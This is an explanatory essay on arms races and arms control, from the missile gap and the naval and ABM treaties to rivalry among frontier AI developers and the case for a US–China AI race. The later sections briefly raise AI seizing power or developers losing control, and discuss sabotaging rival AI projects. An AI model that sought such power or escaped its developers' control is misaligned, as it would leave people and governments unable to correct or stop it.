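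Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961 and soon found that the missile gap was "in our favor", as he recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. Yet by 1967 the United States had 1,000 land-based Minuteman missile launchers and another 656 missile launchers on submarines. In a speech that year on "mutual deterrence", McNamara (1967) argued that security required planning for a "worst plausible case". He conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

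The mistaken forecast cannot explain the whole build-up, because the agencies corrected it in September 1961, before the first Minuteman was ready for use. A critic writing in The New York Review of Books at the time blamed the political power of the arms industry and its military allies. The CIA's history concludes that the estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, though the agency was judging its own work.

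### Racing against a rival that had stopped

The American atomic bomb project also continued after its original rival dropped out. It began because scientists feared a German bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". As Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans and judged the task the same way. The Germans were aware of the possibilities, but at about the time the Americans decided to start building a bomb, the Germans decided it would take too much effort.

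By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to consider the matter settled while any contrary evidence remained. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was inspecting German laboratories behind the advancing Allied armies, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, the only scientist to leave because Germany was not building a bomb.

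In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that other scientists most often stayed on the Manhattan Project because they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) attributes the project's undiminished pace after Germany's defeat largely to inertia.

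These are the memories of someone who disagreed with the decision. The war with Japan gave the project a purpose that did not depend on a race. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that American planners had apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists. Rotblat also remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Better information about Germany removed one reason for the project, but by then its leaders had others.

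### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning to build many new *capital ships*, the large battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet, but voters were tired of the expense. The Japanese naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that limits would also hold back the much richer Americans, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. When the powers met in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they all stop building at once. According to a history from K-State, an American university, this would leave fleets about half as large as the US Navy's senior advisers had originally wanted, and the advisers protested without success.

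The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships. The numbers of ships scrapped or cancelled come from the encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

| | Limit in tons | Ratio | Existing or planned ships given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 30 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 23 |
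| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 17 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | – |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | – |

The Americans got these terms partly because they could predict what Japan would accept. Japan had asked for seven-tenths of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its delegates' telegrams and knew that it would settle for six-tenths. Hughes could therefore hold out for the lower figure.

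The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A capital ship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British navy thought that small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but not large ones.

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped most battleship construction for a decade, but navies shifted their efforts to ships it restricted less. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, did not limit how many a country could have. Navies began building large cruisers up to the permitted size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Under this agreement, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they also postponed replacing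 old capital ships until after 1936.

Many Japanese officers had always resented the lower ratio, and they gained influence as the armed forces came to dominate the government. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, though the treaty had allowed only 35,000. Other navies learned that Japan was building large ships, but Japan hid the *Yamato*'s true size and the calibre of its guns until the end of the war.

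The treaty saved governments money on capital ships for more than a decade, but it did not prevent the war in the Pacific. Governments would probably have saved some of that money anyway, because voters and legislatures were reluctant to pay for large fleets and the Depression soon cut budgets further.

### Missile defences

By the mid-1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. If one country wants at least 200 warheads to get through, and its rival builds 100 interceptors that each stop one, the first country can restore its position by adding 100 warheads. McNamara privately estimated that such a contest would cost each side $30–40 billion over two decades and leave neither better off.

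In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson put this argument to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, but American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* records that Kosygin was not convinced. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. The United States closed its only site in 1976 because it had concluded that the site was not worth the cost.

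Each side could check the other's compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by satellite, because an effective missile defence needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty's rules on location. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived the breach, partly because one radar could not quickly give the Soviet Union a working defence of the whole country.

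As with cruisers, the competition shifted to weapons that were not limited. A separate agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both sides fitted several warheads to each missile.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and military advantage at once when it negotiated the missile-defence treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers also used arms control to preserve their joint dominance over other countries. A country may therefore join a treaty because it expects to gain on its rivals, and may want to leave when that expectation changes.

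In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Bush wanted defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, which the treaty did not bind. Russia responded by abandoning a separate agreement on reducing nuclear weapons, and later developed weapons designed to evade missile defences. But the United States and Russia continued to cut their long-range nuclear forces for years, so the end of the treaty did not immediately restart the earlier race to build more of them.

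### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling disease-causing organisms as weapons. It has no inspection system. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin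 acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A mistaken belief about the United States may have helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had ended its own programme. Without inspections, the Americans had no convincing way to show that they had.

### Why states rarely agree to inspections

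Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rival states often refuse inspections that could detect cheating and spare them an expensive arms race, because inspectors learn about more than the forbidden weapons. An inspector who checks that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

They model a state that is tempted to arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period, a secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success leaves the state better off by *G* than if its rival catches and punishes it. If the effort fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. A successful effort reveals itself, because the state wants to use its new power to get concessions. Avoiding an arms race or war creates a benefit *S*, which is the most that the rival can offer as a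 reward for compliance. Leaving out discounting, the state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it after cheating. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the expected gain is 4, and the rival must detect 33% of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the expected gain rises to 9, and the rival must detect 88%. Weapons that a state can develop quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

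But inspection must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than keep the agreement. If inspection reveals that much at a detection rate of 60%, an agreement is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed only cheating, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

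The historical evidence includes failures as well as successes. In the 1920s and 1930s, governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and conscription could expand an army quickly. Verifying compliance would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it as promised.

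In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed weapons inspections even after suspending its weapons programmes. The agency that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence officers had infiltrated the inspection teams while their government was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

Better inspection methods can reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile facility at any time, then realised that it could not accept this on its own territory. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range land-based missiles limited access to production sites much more tightly. Inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

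Another remedy is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides must then trust the inspector to report cheating and to keep everything else secret, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how easily that trust can fail.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal means that neither side arms, so a treaty that one side secretly breaks is not a deal. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed although they could not detect cheating, therefore only seems to contradict the theory.

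The model also assumes that states will punish cheating when they detect it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Better detection will not deter cheating by a rival that expects no response.

### What helped, and how far the cases can be trusted

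Limits on battleships and missile defences had advantages that the ban on biological weapons lacked. Ships and radars are large and easy to count, and a country that breaks the limits needs years to gain much from it, which gives others time to respond. A laboratory making biological weapons looks much like one making vaccines, and can produce a dangerous quantity quickly. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons.

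Visible weapons are not enough to produce a treaty, however. Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships just as easily before the First World War, yet British proposals for a pause in construction failed, and both countries kept building until 1914. Although both had an interest in saving money, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for slowing down, and Britain refused.

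High costs helped states agree to limits in Washington in 1922 and in the negotiations over missile defence, because each side would have had to spend heavily and expected its rival to offset any gain. Biological weapons were comparatively cheap, so giving them up saved much less.

Similar strength may also help rivals agree on limits, but the evidence is mixed. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American limit because it expected to do even worse in an unrestricted race. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on freezing nuclear delivery systems in 1964, when the Americans were far ahead, but agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Since the balance of power changed over the same years, these two negotiations alone cannot show whether satellites or similar strength mattered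 more.

The races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so their theory covers important cases. But they chose only a few settings, and did so because the settings varied widely, not because they were typical. Historians also write more about treaties that were signed, or that collapsed dramatically, than about proposals that led to no agreement or weapons that governments quietly decided not to build.

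Even a treaty that every party obeys may have changed little, because governments are most willing to give up weapons they no longer want. The United States kept its promise under the Biological Weapons Convention not to make such weapons, but it had given them up more than two years before signing.

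## AI developers: what their documents and data show

An AI company's promise to stop training stronger models is harder to keep than a promise to give up unwanted weapons, because stopping would hurt the company most when its rivals were moving fastest. Several *frontier developers*, companies that train models among the most capable available, have written down what they would do in that situation.

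### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It made if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards and would pause development if it could not provide them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

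Even the first version had an exception for dangerous rivals, and later policies made it easier to use.

| Date | Company | What a rival does | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Develops AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Reaches, or is about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
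| April 2025 | OpenAI | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

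Under such a clause, a single reckless release can lower the standard for every developer if each company only has to be somewhat stricter than the laxest. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

These clauses are good evidence that the companies respond to incentives. The companies announced that their caution would depend on their rivals' behaviour, much as players in the AI race experiment tended to follow their rival's last move.

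### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

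Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The company changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do. Selection played no visible part in the change, since Anthropic said it had so far been able to provide the required safeguards at reasonable cost.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides its rivals in the accompanying announcement. It admits that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took longer, and more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some future safeguards might be impossible for any company to provide alone.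 RAND, for example, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against theft by the most capable states.

The new policy still contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
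- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless or secretive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader skimps most on safety when the second team is just behind, which suggests that this case is particularly dangerous. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

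Williams and Freund point out that the old policy was already conditional but the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now promises less, and will do more if others do or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters when companies copy each other. In the race experiment, two players who copied each other would stay safe if both began with Safe, but would never slow down if both began with Unsafe. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but if every company waits for the others to adopt stronger ones, none of them will.

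Critics mainly reply that a promise a company drops when it becomes inconvenient was never worth much. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now dismiss all such commitments by AI companies. Williams and Freund worry that a company will find it easier to publish a frank risk report and then release a dangerous model than to release one by breaking a public pledge to pause. They also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

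They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards. The new policy requires regular risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

The original policy influenced competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its publication, so companies can copy each other's caution as well as their haste. Williams and Freund fear that the retreat will spread in the same way. A policy that its author can rewrite also provides only weak reassurance. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, according to the company's policy page (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic has still held back voluntarily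 since dropping the pledge, as its chief executive describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026).

### Testing and launch dates

Evidence that rivalry has shortened safety testing is weaker. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* mentions scrutiny of OpenAI's compressed testing and criticism of its release of the model GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests at the time. Testing may take less time because it is less thorough or because computers run the same tests faster, and a company with no rivals might still shorten testing to start selling sooner.

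Google's launch of its chatbot Bard is easier to interpret because it closely followed a rival's. Google announced Bard in February 2023, less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, although it had been developing similar technology for years. Bard's promotional material contained a mistake about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors reacted to a public error, but when a hurried company skips precautions, they usually can't see it.

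### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps a company build better AI, its lead could widen by itself, provided that growth keeps accelerating and rivals cannot copy fast enough. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

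METR relied on an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how METR's estimate varied with the method.

| Models and method | Speed since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main method | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
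| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI help alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). METR is confident that the faster growth of computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI help probably mattered more in late 2025.

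New training methods can also speed up progress without help from AI researchers' own tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both findings come mostly from tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, so progress on messier work may be slower.

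Much of the acceleration is invisible from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems improving their successors.) The acceleration becomes clear only after adding the models that Anthropic had not released. This is the hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh describe, and neither rivals nor governments can see it.

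Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, and it suggests Anthropic thinks rivals could copy some of what it has learned. But without that evidence, outsiders can't check why METR reached its conclusion.

METR's visit also shows what can go wrong when a company measures itself against its own threshold. Under the February policy, Anthropic's strictest recommendations would apply once a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In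 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

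OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's AI agents, working without human help, completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%.

Results varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of tasks that involved complex code for running finished models. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI cautioned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably be slower than measures of this kind suggest.

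The amount of code that researchers write is an even less reliable guide. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, considers a case in which coding takes up half of each project and the rest of the work cannot be sped up. Even instantaneous coding would then only double the number of finished projects and the amount of code they use. If researchers write eight times as much code, much of the extra code must be going into something other than finishing projects of the same kind, such as trying out ideas that do not work.

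### What keeps rivals close

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a company that doubles its speed doesn't gain on its rivals if they double theirs too. OpenAI's success rate also doubled, but on a different measure, so we can't use the two figures to tell which company is advancing faster.

The difference between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic's lead is compounding, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Measuring a compounding lead convincingly would require comparing the same companies' best internal models repeatedly over several years. Companies have little reason to allow this, since each would learn how far ahead the others were.

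The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the leading models. If everyone speeds up and the lag stays the same, the difference in capability still grows. For example, if progress became twice as fast, a six-month lag would equal a year of progress at the old speed. But the leader would still have only six months to exploit its advantage.

Rivals can also copy each other. In *distillation*, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's policy once committed it to protecting its less capable models against distillation, but the company removed that commitment in October 2024 because it judged that those models did not yet have dangerous abilities. Anyone who stole a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. Staff who leave take knowledge with them too, and former OpenAI employees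 founded Anthropic in 2021.

Copying limits how far a leader can pull ahead by speeding up. In the earlier example of a follower that copies half the gap each year, doubling the leader's growth from 10% to 20% a year would raise its lead only from 20% to 40%. The lead could grow further if the leader became harder to copy. This is possible because outsiders cannot distil a model that a company keeps to itself.

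Chips are another constraint, because AI agents need a lot of computing power. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. A company with a limited supply of chips has to divide them between these agents, training new models and serving customers, so a leader cannot always turn a better research method into faster progress immediately. But the same shortage hurts a poorer rival more, especially if the leader can afford to buy the chips first.

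### Expert opinion

Many experts believe competition makes AI more dangerous. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as AI systems with dangerous capabilities and among the highest of all the risks. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, though the financial threshold is much lower.

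The experts estimated that even if people took practical steps to reduce the 24 risks, five of them, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, would each still have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave competitive dynamics a lower chance, between 5% and 10%.

These figures record beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. The survey also could not test whether competition leads to unsafe releases, because its definition of the risk already assumed that racing makes them more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies competition as an amplifier that makes other risks more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate kind of harm. An expert who expects a hurried company to release a model that helps terrorists could therefore count the same disaster under competition, dangerous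 capabilities and weapons.

### What the money rewards

If competition selects among AI developers, their revenues should show it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

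Differences of this size change an industry quickly. Suppose one company has four times the revenue of another, but its revenue grows 3.5-fold a year while the other's grows tenfold. The smaller company overtakes it after about 16 months. More revenue also buys more computing power, which can help make the next model better. This is selection even though neither company has failed, because resources are shifting towards the faster-growing one.

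It is much less clear that the market selects for haste. For most of the period Todd describes, the faster-growing company was Anthropic, the one with a public pledge to pause. This does not show that customers reward caution, because the pledge had not yet forced Anthropic to stop, and they may simply have preferred its products. Only a long pause that rivals did not join would show whether a company loses customers and investors by slowing down.

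Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that AI stocks fell in September 2026 after the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. This may hint that investors expected slower growth, but frightening warnings about the technology appeared the same week and could have lowered prices by themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI were also not yet listed, so the fall affected other companies' shares. Both were preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay his company's sale.

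Martin thinks the companies see themselves as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. If an assurance would be enough, they are in a milder game, in which each firm does best by matching its rival. Investors could turn this into a true prisoner's dilemma by paying so much for a lead that breaking an agreement would be profitable.

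We cannot infer from heavy spending alone how much of the pace comes from rivalry. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on data centres, chips and other AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027, or roughly $800 billion. A company with no competitors might also invest heavily if its revenue were growing several-fold a year. Similarly, in Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel would have kept improving its chips without AMD.

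Ambition is another possible cause. In its September report, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its reasons included cheaper AI for everyone and faster progress on safety, and a company might pursue these aims without a rival. The clauses about competitors are stronger evidence of rivalry than the spending, because the companies state there that another developer's behaviour would change their own.

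Whatever its cause, the spending may still make a slowdown harder. Martin argues that with so much invested in AI, a decision that hurt these companies commercially would probably affect the whole American economy. A government that asked them to slow down would have to accept some of that economic loss.

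## Governments: how the United States and China treat the AI lead

A government that asks its AI companies to slow down must also consider what foreign companies will do. American supporters of racing mostly worry about China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing in detail before arguing against it.

### The case for racing

The case has four premises:

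- Somebody can build AGI soon.
- The first state to control it gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state.
- A rival with such an advantage would be a grave threat, especially if it were authoritarian.
- At least one rival is racing or is likely to start.

If all four are true, a state that slows down alone gives up control of its future to its rival. American officials have made similar arguments. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

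Supporters also answer the objection that haste is dangerous by arguing that slower model development could slow safety research, especially if advanced AI comes to do much of that research. They add that a state far ahead can use some of its lead to be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is.

### How well the premises hold up

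Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept the premises and argue that supporters underestimate the harm. Learning to make AI do what its developers intend would remove the danger of AI itself seizing power, but its owners could still misuse it, and a frightened rival could still start a war to stop them. Preventing these disasters takes laws and international agreements, which better models cannot do much to speed up.

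Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI systems that do safety research could make up some of the lost time, but a company in a close race has a reason to use them for capabilities research instead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether leading in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. A state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and even with an excellent design for a new weapon, it would still have to build thousands of them. Followers can also catch up through theft or distillation. The best reply is that self-improving AI could open up a huge lead before anyone caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its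 own AI, leaving no state with the advantage. These arguments make a decisive advantage less likely but don't rule it out, and a government might find even a 10% chance frightening.

They summarise the argument with payoffs for two states in the same position. The table shows one state's payoffs, and only their ranking is meant to matter.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
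|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters' view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the dangers** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting the decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the bottom row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race, if its choice did not affect the rival's.

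Their conclusion also depends on the claim that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. Taking the numbers literally, if the rival has a 40% chance of racing when the state holds back and an 80% chance when it races, holding back is worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.4. If the rival's chance of racing is 60% whatever the state does, racing is worth 1.8 and holding back 1.2. The better choice therefore depends mainly on whether the rival would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

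Sanctions could also change the answer by making racing alone worth less than 3. Each state would then do best by matching the other, and reassurance could keep both from racing.

### Sprints, sabotage and closing windows

When a lead compounds, a state has more reason to move fast early. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, a 10% head start became an elevenfold lead. The state also has a reason to slow its rival, because setting the rival back six months is worth about as much as gaining six months.

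*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for a state to stop its rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their scheme, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), states threaten to wreck any project that aims at superintelligence. They would start with covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every state expects this response, none gains by starting such a project.

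MAIM requires rivals to be able to see each other's projects and roughly agree on which ones would provoke an attack, though they don't have to trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could delay progress but not stop it permanently, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. If companies use AI to secure their networks, sabotage and hacking may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A state might then fire them because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model. The missile gap shows how badly intelligence agencies can misjudge a secret programme.

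Even without a policy of this kind, a state may attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning all of it in a war today. The state that is behind in AI would suffer losses worth 15 in the war, so it can expect 35 from fighting now. If its rival gains a decisive advantage, it can expect to keep only 10. The rival could promise to go on sharing equally, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was dominant.

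If the weaker state is sure that its rival will gain the advantage, it does better by fighting now. If it puts the chance at one in five and otherwise expects to keep its half, waiting is worth 42, which is better than fighting. In this example, fighting becomes the better choice when the state puts the chance above 37.5%. A government that announces that the winner of the AI race will take everything may therefore make its rival more likely to fight, even if the announcement is false.

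If the leader expects its rival to catch up within six months, it too has a reason to demand concessions, or to attack, while it is still ahead.

### Chip controls and their reversals

The United States has mostly tried to slow China by limiting its access to chips, but has changed course several times.

| Date | American action | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of the best AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips | Reduced |
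| October 2023 | Extends the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them | Reduced |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, another chip designed for China | Reduced |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Increased |
| December 2025 | Agrees to license the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue | Increased |
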